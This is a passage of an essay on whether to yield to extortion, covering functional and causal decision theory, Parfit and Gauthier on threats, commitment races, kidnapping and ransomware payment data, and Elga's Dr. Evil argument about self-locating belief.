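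A causal decision theorist can also become a refuser, but she has to bind herself early enough to influence the blackmailer's prediction. After the program has started, a binding promise to refuse would only guarantee the loss of a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would pay for the opportunity to bind herself in advance. It is worth up to 1,000 dollars to her if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, and up to 100 dollars if he wrongly threatens 0.09 per cent of refusers.

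Another reason for her to refuse may be that other threateners are watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this may explain why many people feel so strongly that one should never give in. This reason has little force in Fred's case, because nobody can threaten humanity again after everyone has walked into the camps. At most, a refusal might discourage the aliens from trying the same thing on another planet.

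Functional decision theory doesn't always recommend refusing either. If the aliens study each species and threaten only those they expect to yield, it recommends refusing. If they send spheres to every planet whose brain scans they intercept, humanity's policy has no effect on whether it receives the ultimatum. In that case, on Fred's figures, the theory would recommend the death camps, even though it is the decision theory best known for resisting blackmail.

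### Schelling, Parfit and Gauthier

The idea that someone might gain by being unable to respond sensibly to a threat is much older than these theories. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargaining power often comes from giving up the freedom to back down. He also observed that a threat only works if it reaches its victim, so a person nobody can contact is hard to coerce.

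The philosopher Derek Parfit based an example on Schelling's idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber says he will shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. He no longer responds to threats, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. As with the aliens, the threatened harm falls on people the target cares about. Parfit thought it was rational to take the drug, but he didn't think this made the man's behaviour under its influence rational.

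Parfit drew the same distinction for someone who makes himself visibly disposed to ignore threats. Such a person can free himself from a neighbour who keeps threatening to blow up their island. But if the neighbour makes one more threat and means it, Parfit thought it would be irrational to ignore it and let them both die.

In his work of the 1980s, including *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, and he applied this to carrying out a deterrent threat that had failed. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he adopted a stricter test, under which one should continue with a plan only if one expects to do better by continuing than one would have done without ever adopting it. Keeping a burdensome promise can pass this test because the promise has usually brought some benefit already, but carrying out a failed threat does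 not pass.

The stricter test seems to favour yielding when a target's refusal has failed to deter the threat. She would have lost K if she had never adopted the policy, but if she sticks to it now, she can expect to lose e × H, which may be a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of their theory, but his earlier view is closer to theirs on this point.

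### When the deterrent has failed

The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes Parfit's complaint about the newer theory. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and you know you will never face anything like this again. Functional decision theory can imply that you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz asks how this is relevant when you have already received one and can no longer avoid it.

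A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the theory recommends paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. If ruin costs a million dollars, the theory recommends refusing to pay one dollar only when the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer that accurate is possible, and that refusing would still be the wrong recommendation.

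*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case with higher stakes, in which you must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because agents who take it nearly always find it empty and save 100 dollars. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should accept a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings you most.

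The same conflict appears with the aliens. Suppose that a humanity that yields is sure to be threatened, and that one threatener in 200 ignores his target's policy and always carries out his threats. Always yielding leads to ten billion deaths. Always refusing leads to a trillion deaths with a probability of one in 200, or five billion on average, so it is the better policy. But if a humanity known to refuse is threatened, it knows that it is facing one of these rare threateners. Refusing will now lead to a trillion deaths, and yielding to ten billion. A causal decision theorist who hasn't bound herself to refuse yields at this point. An updateless agent refuses, because she follows the policy she chose based on the odds before the threat.

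In the blackmail and bomb cases, the harm from following the policy falls on the person who follows it, but here it falls on the captives. A trillion of them are tortured under a policy that would have kept other captives from being created and tortured in situations that didn't arise. A defender can say that the policy reduces expected suffering, which is what a target who cares about captives wants. A critic can answer that it doesn't help the captives who actually exist.

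Defenders point out that Guaranteed Payoffs has drawbacks too. Parfit described a hitchhiker stranded in the desert whose only hope is a driver who can read his face. The driver will take him to town only if he expects to be paid on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker would know for certain that he would be better off keeping his money. If he follows Guaranteed Payoffs, the driver can tell that he wouldn't pay and leaves him in the desert.

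Another defender imagined a predictor who offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking two dollars to her one. If she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who follows the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her dollar when she loses, so she never collects when she wins, even though the bet is in her favour.

Defenders also say that critics want a deterrent they can cancel if it fails. If a target would cancel it, a good predictor knows this and threatens her. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this interpretation and tests it on the bomb case. It makes refusal easier to understand because the target has already made her choice and is now living with its worst result.

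This reply works well for someone who really did commit herself, but it doesn't show that someone who never did should act as though she had. MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between assessing different things, such as acts, agents and decision procedures. The best kind of agent to be may sometimes perform an act that isn't the best available. Schwarz similarly concedes that an engineer who wanted her agents to do well over their lifetimes might build them to refuse, but he denies that this settles what an agent should do once someone has threatened her. He adds that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

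One commenter objected that Schwarz assumes "you" are the real victim, when you might be a hypothetical version the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His answer would be weaker if the blackmailer predicted his behavior by running a conscious simulation of him.

### Refusing because one hates to yield

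Schwarz has another explanation of successful refusal, which doesn't require a new theory of choice. A vengeful but otherwise ordinary causal decision theorist may prefer having her secret exposed to letting a blackmailer profit. She will then refuse because she wants to, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. He thinks evolution may have given people pride and concern for others partly for such reasons.

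A dislike of yielding works better against threats to take a dollar or expose a scandal than against threats to kill a trillion captives. With H at 10^12, K at 10^10 and e at 1, a causal decision theorist refuses only if she minds yielding itself at least as much as she would mind 990 billion deaths. Someone with that much pride would also reject many demands that she ought to meet. An absolute rule against helping murderers might work instead, since a person who follows it doesn't weigh the numbers.

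### Does the threatener's prediction depend on the target?

Functional decision theory also needs an account of when a prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill points out that one can predict choices without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots usually take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English usually take two, a predictor could do fairly well just by asking where people come from. Under functional decision theory, this would presumably count as a mere correlation, and the agent should take both boxes.

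The aliens might work the same way. Perhaps they have never modelled Thud and know only that species which broadcast hospital dramas tend to surrender. Their prediction may still be accurate, but Thud's procedure has no influence on it. Under the theory, he should then compare the outcomes as a causal decision theorist does.

Even when the threatener does run a model, MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether the model runs the same algorithm as the target. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same there as here, but the same thing in different notation if it has the opposite meaning. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct.

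Functional decision theory asks what other algorithms would do if a mathematical function gave an output that it cannot give. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 Substack essay, argues that this question has no answer when the algorithms are similar but not identical. Yudkowsky and Soares had already described how to identify such dependencies between algorithms as an open problem. The essay also claims that no academic decision theorist accepts the theory.

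This is a serious gap in the theory, but a target can adopt a policy of refusing without filling it. If she publishes a commitment that she can't revoke, and threateners read it before deciding whom to threaten, her policy affects them through ordinary cause and effect. The gap matters most to a target who has made no commitment and hopes that the threatener has somehow foreseen her refusal.

### Extortion or trade?

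A policy of refusing extortion must define which demands count as extortion. One reader of the story imagined asking a noisy neighbour to turn his music down. In one version, the neighbour says he just likes it loud but will turn it down for ten dollars. In the other, he admits that he plays it loudly so that people will pay him to stop. Either way, you can put up with the noise or pay ten dollars for quiet. But the first neighbour would have made the noise anyway, so you are glad that he is willing to bargain, whereas you would be better off if the second had never thought of asking for money.

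The same test applies to a powerful being that is already torturing simulated people and offers to stop for a price. If it started the torture to pressure you, a policy of refusing might have prevented it. If it started because it enjoys torture, your policy had no effect on that decision. In that case, a and b are equal in the policy condition, so you should pay whenever K is less than the harm that payment prevents.

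One participant in a LessWrong discussion accepted this distinction but pointed out that it can depend on events in the arbitrarily distant past. A being that now genuinely enjoys torture might have decided a billion years ago to acquire the taste so that it could make better threats. If it did so because it expected people to give in, a policy of never giving in might also have prevented it from acquiring the taste. The target therefore needs to know both what the threatener prefers and why. An ordinary extortionist also has a reason to claim that he enjoys carrying out his threats.

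*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests measuring threats against what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. According to the essay, this can give odd results. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically counts as extortion, because it threatens to make an egoist worse off unless he does something he wouldn't otherwise do. Most people accept the law because the average person benefits from it.

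Rewards can also closely resemble threats. In another reader's example, aliens are about to trade niobium for Earth's cobalt when they reveal that they employ billions of cloned humans in their mines. They treat the miners well, and offer to give them ice cream if Earth hands over the cobalt for nothing. If Earth refuses, nobody is worse off than before, so this isn't extortion. But it would be extortion if the aliens had been about to hand out the ice cream anyway and held it back to get free cobalt.

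Some participants suspected that calling a demand "blackmail" merely restates the decision to refuse it. The policy condition avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on how often demands of a given kind would arrive under each policy and how much the target would lose to them. But the target still has to define the kinds. She will turn down useful trades if she defines them too broadly, and threateners will reword their demands to get around the policy if she defines them too narrowly.

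### Who commits first?

So far the threatener has predicted the target's response and adjusted to it. He might instead commit himself to carrying out the threat and leave her to adjust. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but the target might just as plausibly foresee his commitment and give in, so better prediction on both sides doesn't determine who wins.

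The strategist Herman Kahn illustrated the problem with two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. One can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window while the other is watching. If both do it at once, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo called such contests commitment races in a 2019 post on LessWrong. Each side has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned what the other is doing, so the race may end with two incompatible commitments, in this case a threatener bound to torture and a target bound to refuse.

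If a target checks whether the threatener has bound himself to follow through whatever she does, and finds that he has, yielding seems sensible. But if threateners know that she will respond this way, they have a reason to bind themselves, so it is unclear whether she should check at all. The table shows the expected deaths in the earlier case, where one threatener in 200 is bound in this way, if a yielding target is sure to receive a threat.

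| Target's policy | No other threatener can bind himself | The others can bind themselves, and do so when it works |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Always refuse | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Inspect, and yield only to a threatener who has bound himself | 50 million | 10 billion |

Inspection, which means yielding only to threateners who have bound themselves to carry out their threats, is by far the best policy if binding is difficult, but it is as bad as always yielding if binding is easy. A target might try to yield only to threateners who would have bound themselves even if she had been certain to refuse. She would then have to find out when and why each threatener bound himself, and one who could forge his own history would fool her.

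Refusing to look at a threat resembles Schelling's advice to stay out of contact, but a target who doesn't look can't recognise the rare threatener whom nothing could have deterred. An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid the information, provided she really would stick to the answer she had settled on before looking.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other's commitments and has to adjust to them. This could help the target, since a threatener able to simulate people can probably predict them well, while they may not understand how he works. He would then see her commitment to refuse without her seeing his commitment to torture. This is less reassuring in Fred's case, because the people whose scans the aliens hold are known mainly for breaking into a laboratory. The aliens may understand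 them very well without understanding Thud.

Another LessWrong participant doubted that abstract reasoning could favour either side, because any argument that the target can protect herself by committing to refuse also implies that the threatener can protect his threat by committing to carry it out. The participant guessed that two very advanced agents might settle on a compromise in which the stronger makes half as many threats and the weaker always gives in, but disliked that result. The argument shows that commitment alone doesn't determine who wins. The outcome can still depend on differences in what each side stands to lose, which matter a great deal here.

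### Threateners who ignore the target's policy

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer gains 1,000 dollars from each victim who pays and loses a million dollars on each one who refuses. Blackmailing people indiscriminately would be profitable only if more than 99.9 per cent of them paid. He therefore has a strong reason to predict carefully who will pay, and a reputation for refusing protects potential victims well.

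Someone who threatens to torture simulations may have no such reason. If carrying out a threat uses resources worth a millionth of what he gains from a surrender, he comes out ahead when slightly more than one target in a million gives in. He can therefore threaten everyone without predicting who will give in. One LessWrong reader suggested that blackmailers could adopt this as a general strategy and never let the chance of payment affect whom they threaten. If targets know that blackmailers work this way, refusing no longer prevents threats. Computing power that makes captives easy to simulate therefore also weakens deterrence. Data on ransoms could partly answer how many human extortionists behave this way.

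A target could try to refuse only those threateners who can predict her, and yield to the rest. In Newcomb-like games, an agent gains nothing by cooperating with a rock that has the word "defect" painted on it, since the rock will do the same whatever she does. Similarly, a target gains nothing by trying to deter a threatener who can't respond to her policy. But a clever threatener can pretend to be unable to respond, and if the target yields to people who seem stupid or reckless, many people will act that way when they threaten her.

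The agent might also give in at random, but rarely enough that threateners still don't gain by threatening her. If making a threat uses up only a millionth of what the threatener would gain from her surrender, she can't give in more than about once in a million times. That does almost nothing to help the captives of threateners who don't care whether they gain.

Some threateners may restrain themselves. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might reason as if it were equally likely to become a threatener or a target. If it believes that its decision is strongly correlated with other agents' decisions, it may conclude that it should never extort anyone, even after discovering that it would have profited. This would reduce the number of dangerous threateners, but it would not protect targets from those who reason differently.

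### Threateners who make mistakes

A threatener may be willing to leave refusers alone and still misjudge the target. The aliens might have underestimated how firm Thud is, or thought that a one-in-a-thousand chance of surrender was worth a few spheres. A secret resolution to refuse doesn't deter them, because it doesn't change their belief about humanity's policy.

Humanity would also find it hard to give threateners an accurate belief about whether it would yield, because it isn't a single agent. Meeting a demand for the death camps would need almost everyone's cooperation, so a stubborn minority could block it. But if the threatener wants something that any one person could hand over, such as a password, only one person has to yield. Suppose a hundred people hold the password and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of yielding. The chance that at least one of them yields is about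 63 per cent.

A mistaken threatener is less dangerous than one who has bound himself to carry out his threat, because he can still learn that he was wrong and stop, which lowers e. The most dangerous threatener acts on a poor prediction and has already made his threat irrevocable, for instance by leaving it to a program that runs without him.

### Refusing or retaliating

Refusing denies a threatener what he wants, while retaliating also harms him for trying. One reader of the story wanted a decision rule that would take humanity to war with extortionists. Another replied that such a rule is meant to prevent extortion, not to cause wars, so it makes sense only against extortionists whom the prospect of war could deter.

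Retaliation is most useful when threats are cheap. As before, G is what the threatener gains from surrender, k the cost of the threat and p his estimate of the chance that the target yields. If retaliation after a refusal would cost him x, the threat is worth making when

p × G > k + (1 − p) × x

If p is one in 1,000 and k is a millionth of G, refusal alone won't deter the extortionist, but retaliation will if he would lose slightly more than a thousandth of G. A small but reliable punishment can therefore deter him even when a very firm refusal can't, because it imposes a loss that simulating torture naturally doesn't.

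*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a second button to the example of Alice and Bob. Bob's button destroys 2,000 dollars of her money and 1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs her 2,500 dollars instead of 500, and costs him 11,000 instead of 10,000, so each dollar she loses costs him 4.40 instead of 20. According to the essay, people may find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, but preparing to retaliate can look like preparing to threaten, and both sides may escalate.

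When deterrence fails, the target also loses y each time she retaliates. A policy of refusing and retaliating is therefore better than yielding only when b × (e × H + y) is less than a × K, where b is now lower because of the punishment. Against threateners who can't be deterred, she loses y without preventing any threats.

Crushing the aliens' spheres in retaliation would also destroy the captives inside them and might trigger the promised replacements.

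## What do real kidnappings and ransom demands show about refusing?

A policy of refusing works only if threateners approach known refusers less often. The only evidence on whether they do comes from threats against ordinary humans. Political kidnapping offers the most useful data, because governments have declared different policies and researchers can count victims by nationality.

The United States adopted its policy of refusal without reviewing the alternatives. In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September took hostages at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum and demanded that several countries release prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon replied that the United States would not give in. *We do not negotiate with terrorists* (Chatham House, 2022) describes his reply as seemingly off the cuff. Hours later, the gunmen murdered two American diplomats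 and a Belgian official. Nixon's reply became general policy. Its defenders say that it protects Americans by making them worthless to kidnappers, while some experienced negotiators say that it causes unnecessary deaths.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, supply the best evidence for refusing. They studied political kidnappings between 1978 and 2013, using a model that treats each month's number as a random draw around an underlying rate and looks for dates when that rate changed. They estimated that terrorists' success in winning concessions increased later kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and by 26 to 57 per cent over the whole period. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Todd Sandler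 says that a government that gives in is "trading one for one", since each hostage it recovers leads to about one more kidnapping.

The model covers three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Eight of those ten belong to the EU, so the last two groups overlap heavily. Jenkins's 2018 review for the research organisation RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won a concession.

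| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

No group in the table always refused or always paid. Even after 2001, kidnappers of Americans got something in about one case in ten, and kidnappers of people from the paying countries got nothing in about three cases out of four. Comparing governments that always paid with governments that never did might show a larger effect.

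The true effect may be smaller for other reasons too. The study estimates that the rate of kidnappings of Americans and Britons would have risen by 87 per cent if their governments had conceded more, but it doesn't show that the rate fell. Jenkins points out that some of al-Qaeda's kidnappers worked in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans, so geography may explain part of the European increase. The numbers are also small, with kidnappers taking an average of only eight Americans a year between 1970 and 2016.

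Suppose the figure of 87 per cent is right and measures the whole difference between yielding and refusing. Then a is 1.87 times b in the policy condition, and refusing is better only if e × H is less than 1.87 times K. If the aliens always carry out their threats and the torture is only as bad as death, e × H is a hundred times K. In that case, deterrence as strong as the study found among human kidnappers would be far too weak to justify refusing the aliens.

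### Counting hostages by nationality

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Its database covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. In the longer series that Jenkins uses, which runs from 1970 to 2016, the United States and Britain, whose governments most openly refuse to pay, had the most citizens kidnapped. That series includes 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans.

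Totals like these are weak evidence about deterrence, because they don't account for how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. Sandler accepts that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does, but thinks kidnappers would take even more of them if it paid ransoms, so both findings could be true.

The two sides disagree about how kidnappers choose their victims. The case for national refusal assumes that kidnappers prefer people whose governments pay. Loertscher and Milton, who studied jihadist kidnappings for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in 2015, concluded that kidnappers often take whoever happens to be in the wrong place. They found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, despite France's reputation for paying. In some countries, according to Jenkins, criminal gangs seize anyone they can and sell the hostages to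 terrorists. One country's policy can't do much to deter kidnappers who learn a victim's nationality only after the kidnapping.

Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusals prevent it, though he admits his case isn't firm. In 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, and it later released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to negotiate. Uruguay's guerrillas often wanted publicity and made no demands at all. Other groups have used hostages as shields against bombing, or killed them to attract recruits. Concessions add a motive for kidnapping, but refusing to make them doesn't remove these other motives.

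### What happens to the hostages

Refusing to pay seems to make things much worse for people already taken hostage. In New America's database, jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than the United Kingdom, 33 per cent of the Britons and 25 per cent of the Americans. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria and none of the four Americans. Ransom policy probably explains only part of the difference, because these groups were also especially hostile to the United States.

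In 2010 France decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in the database came after that. However, five of those 12 hostages died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for attempted or threatened raids, and France still paid some ransoms. We therefore can't tell from these deaths what refusing to pay would have done by itself.

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose jihadists kidnap 100 citizens of a country that pays, and free 81 of them. If refusing to pay had reduced kidnappings by as much as the highest estimate implies, they would have kidnapped about 53. About 36 of those would not have come home at the British rate of release, or about 40 at the American rate, compared with 19 if the country pays. So refusal could prevent nearly half of the kidnappings and still leave more people dead or in captivity.

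This calculation is biased against refusal, because it assumes that ransom policy explains the whole difference in release rates. It also leaves out the people whom terrorists later kill with weapons bought with ransom money, and those deaths count against paying. According to Jenkins, Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, while Argentina's could raise more than that from a single kidnapping.

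### Other payers and punishment

When a government refuses to pay, kidnappers may only switch to other targets. After Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas targeted companies instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect.

Jenkins concludes that what happens to kidnappers matters more for deterring kidnapping than ransom policy does. American families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are uncommon in the United States because the kidnappers are likely to go to prison. Punishment may deter zealots less. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings. They attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

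### A promise the payer can't check

A family that pays a kidnapper can see whether the hostage comes home, but a target who gives in to save simulated people may never learn whether the torture stopped. Ransomware is a closer comparison in this respect. This malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs that use it also steal copies and threaten to publish them. A victim who pays for the key soon finds out whether it unlocks her files, but one who pays the gang to delete its copies normally can't check whether it did.

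In February 2024, an international police operation took control of the systems of the LockBit gang. LockBit was behind a quarter of the previous year's ransomware attacks, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. The agency announced in *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group* that some of the data on those systems belonged to victims who had paid. In extortion notes quoted by The Record, LockBit had argued that it must keep its promises because otherwise nobody would pay in future.

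That is the usual reason for trusting an extortionist who expects to have more victims. It didn't apply here because future victims couldn't see whether LockBit had deleted anything. According to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), even the affiliates, the hackers who attacked victims with LockBit's software, didn't know that it kept the data. An affiliate could therefore have promised deletion in good faith and been wrong.

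The police did not say in their announcement what share of payers LockBit had deceived, or whether it had used their data against them. It is also unclear how often victims who pay receive new demands. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) would count a fall in repeat attacks as a sign of success, but it describes evidence on ransomware as limited because many victims don't report attacks.

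Older examples also show repeat demands, though they don't supply a rate either. War on the Rocks, a website about defence, says Congress sent a million dollars in the 1790s to free American ships and crews from the pirates of Algiers. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded payment too, and over the next 20 years pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans. A target should therefore consider whether paying will bring further demands from anyone who might hear about it, as well as from the original threatener.

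### Would banning payments stop ransomware?

In January 2025, the British government began consulting on a ban on ransomware payments, either for everyone or only for public bodies and critical national infrastructure. The Home Office forecast that attacks would "eventually" decrease under a ban, but it put no monetary value on the benefits. It estimated that between 11 and 33 per cent of victims pay, so most already refuse, yet gangs collected at least a billion dollars worldwide in 2023.

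The Home Office considered whether a partial ban on ransomware payments would drive gangs towards organisations that could still pay, and judged the risk low because attacks are opportunistic. But if attacks are opportunistic, the argument for a partial ban is also weaker. If gangs don't choose victims by sector, banning hospitals from paying won't lead gangs to spare them, and the ban can deter attacks only by making ransomware less profitable overall.

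British public bodies can't use central government funds to pay ransoms, but gangs still attack them. In March 2024, one gang published three terabytes of patient data stolen from NHS Dumfries and Galloway. Gangs might have attacked more often if public bodies had been willing to pay, but the Home Office gives no comparison that would show this.

In July 2025, the government published its response to the consultation, the Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). A summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*, counts 273 responses and reports majority support for the targeted ban, with mixed views on exemptions. That support doesn't show that the ban would reduce attacks.

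### From hostages to simulated captives

Kidnappers need accomplices and a hiding place, and they risk arrest, but they still target countries whose governments rarely concede. Ransomware gangs can attack far more people for the same effort, and they stay in business even though at least two in three victims refuse to pay. A threatener who needs only computing time could continue with even fewer payers. If he threatens people indiscriminately, the kidnapping studies probably overstate how much refusal would deter him.

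A target also gets less for conceding when captives can be copied. Sandler's estimate of one new kidnapping for each hostage recovered is based on the assumption that the kidnapper must find another victim. A threatener who holds brain scans can release every captive and threaten the same people again the next day, much as LockBit could return a victim's files and keep a copy. Keeping stolen data takes almost no resources, however, while continuing the torture uses power, so the comparison with LockBit is too pessimistic in that respect.

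Jenkins considers catching the kidnappers the most effective remedy, but nobody can catch a threatener in a distant galaxy. Ransomware criminals are an intermediate case. The Home Office says most of them live in Russia and other countries that don't routinely cooperate with British police, so its main hope is to change how victims behave. But police were still able to seize LockBit's servers. When nobody can reach the threatener at all, refusal may be the only defence left, but that doesn't make it any more likely to work.

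All these studies measure how extortionists respond to what happened in earlier cases. If humanity meets only one threatener, and nobody else is watching, its answer can't influence any later threat, so the statistics give it no reason to refuse. The kidnapping data also can't show whether refusal deters a threatener who can predict it, because no kidnapper could simulate the American government to see how it would respond. At best, he could listen to the government's stated policy, and Jenkins thinks that many kidnappers didn't know the policy, didn't believe it or didn't care. A threatener who could simulate the target would be less likely to misjudge the target's policy, but might still not care about it.

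## What if the agent may be one of the simulated people?

Fred's aliens threaten strangers, so General Thud can ignore the ultimatum. That would be harder if the brain scans they intercepted had included his own. The aliens could then run a copy of Thud in a copy of his bedroom, have a copy of Fred wake him with the ultimatum, and torture the copy of Thud if he refused. Neither Thud would know which one he was. Even a man who cares about nobody else would then have a reason to consider surrender, because he might be the captive. The strength of that reason depends on his self-locating belief, meaning his belief about which of several similar observers he is.

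### Dr. Evil's letter

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the Moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) sends him a message explaining that it has built a replica of his battlestation and put a duplicate of him inside, called Dup, whose experiences match his at every moment. Dup is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

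Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, even though the PDF can't harm him and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Whoever is reading the message knows that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in exactly his state of mind. He can't use his memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind to work out which one he is, because Dup has them too. If he is Dup and refuses, the PDF will torture him, and his plans aren't worth that risk. Elga therefore rejects a plan Dr. Evil might have made before the message arrived, which was to ignore any threat of this kind and stay certain that he was Dr. Evil, even though a duplicate who was just as certain would suffer for it.

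Elga supports this with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he doesn't remember waking earlier, but he can't infer the time from this, because he would have no such memory at two either.

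### Why one half?

Elga also claims that Dr. Evil should consider himself as likely to be Dup as to be Dr. Evil. Elga bases this on a principle he calls Indifference: if two predicaments belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike, one should have the same credence, or degree of belief, in being in each.

Elga's principle divides credence only among observers who exist in the same possible world. Without this restriction, you would have to consider it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat, because there is a possible world in which such a brain has exactly your experiences. Elga calls this absurd. The philosopher Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats and notices that their experiences come from a program called "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". These brains are in the same world as the man, so if he is sure that many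 of them are in exactly his state, Elga thinks he should be confident that he is one of them.

The argument for the principle concerns a man called Al:

1. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and both wake up feeling exactly the same. Elga wants to show that Al should then have a credence of one half that he is Al.
2. Suppose the researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, and make the duplicate however it lands. The coin has nothing to do with who anyone is. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10 per cent, and it should stay there if he learns that he is Al.
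3. In another version, the researchers let only one of them wake, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should still be 10 per cent when he wakes, because he has learned nothing relevant to the toss.
4. Waking in that version gives Al the same evidence as waking in step 2 and then learning that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. So this information should also leave his credence in heads at 10 per cent.

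Let HA be Al's credence in step 2 that the coin landed heads and he is Al, TA that it landed tails and he is Al, and TD that it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Steps 2 and 4 then require

HA / (HA + TA) = HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1

TA and TD must therefore be equal. They add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45, which makes HA 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for the possibility that the coin landed heads and he is the duplicate. Al's credence that he is Al is then 0.05 + 0.45, or one half.

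### Is the proof circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept equal credence as a reasonable starting point but argue that Elga's derivation is circular. The problem is step 3, where Al does learn something when he wakes. He now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has any reason to think that he is probably Al, he should become more confident of heads. Let x be his credence in step 2 that he is Al. By Bayes' theorem, when he wakes in step 3 his credence in heads should be

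0.1 × x / (0.1 × x + 0.9 × (1 − x))

If x is 0.9, this comes to 50 per cent. It is 10 per cent only if x is one half, which is what Elga set out to prove.

Elga told them by email that he could avoid the circularity by treating the claim in step 3 as a premise that is plausible in its own right. They agreed that this would avoid it, but didn't find the premise plausible. Elga's paper does give some support for it. If Al trusted his memories, he would wake up relieved to have escaped the coma, but if the coin landed tails, the duplicate would wake up just as relieved. This is a good reason for Al not to be certain that he is Al, but it doesn't show that his credence should be exactly one half, since his memories might still be slight evidence that he is Al.

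### Risk and uncertainty

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson argues that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each number on a fair wheel the same precise probability. Someone who wonders whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century faces uncertainty, because nothing supports a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil also faces uncertainty, because having no reason to think he is one man rather than the other doesn't give him a reason to settle on 50 per cent.

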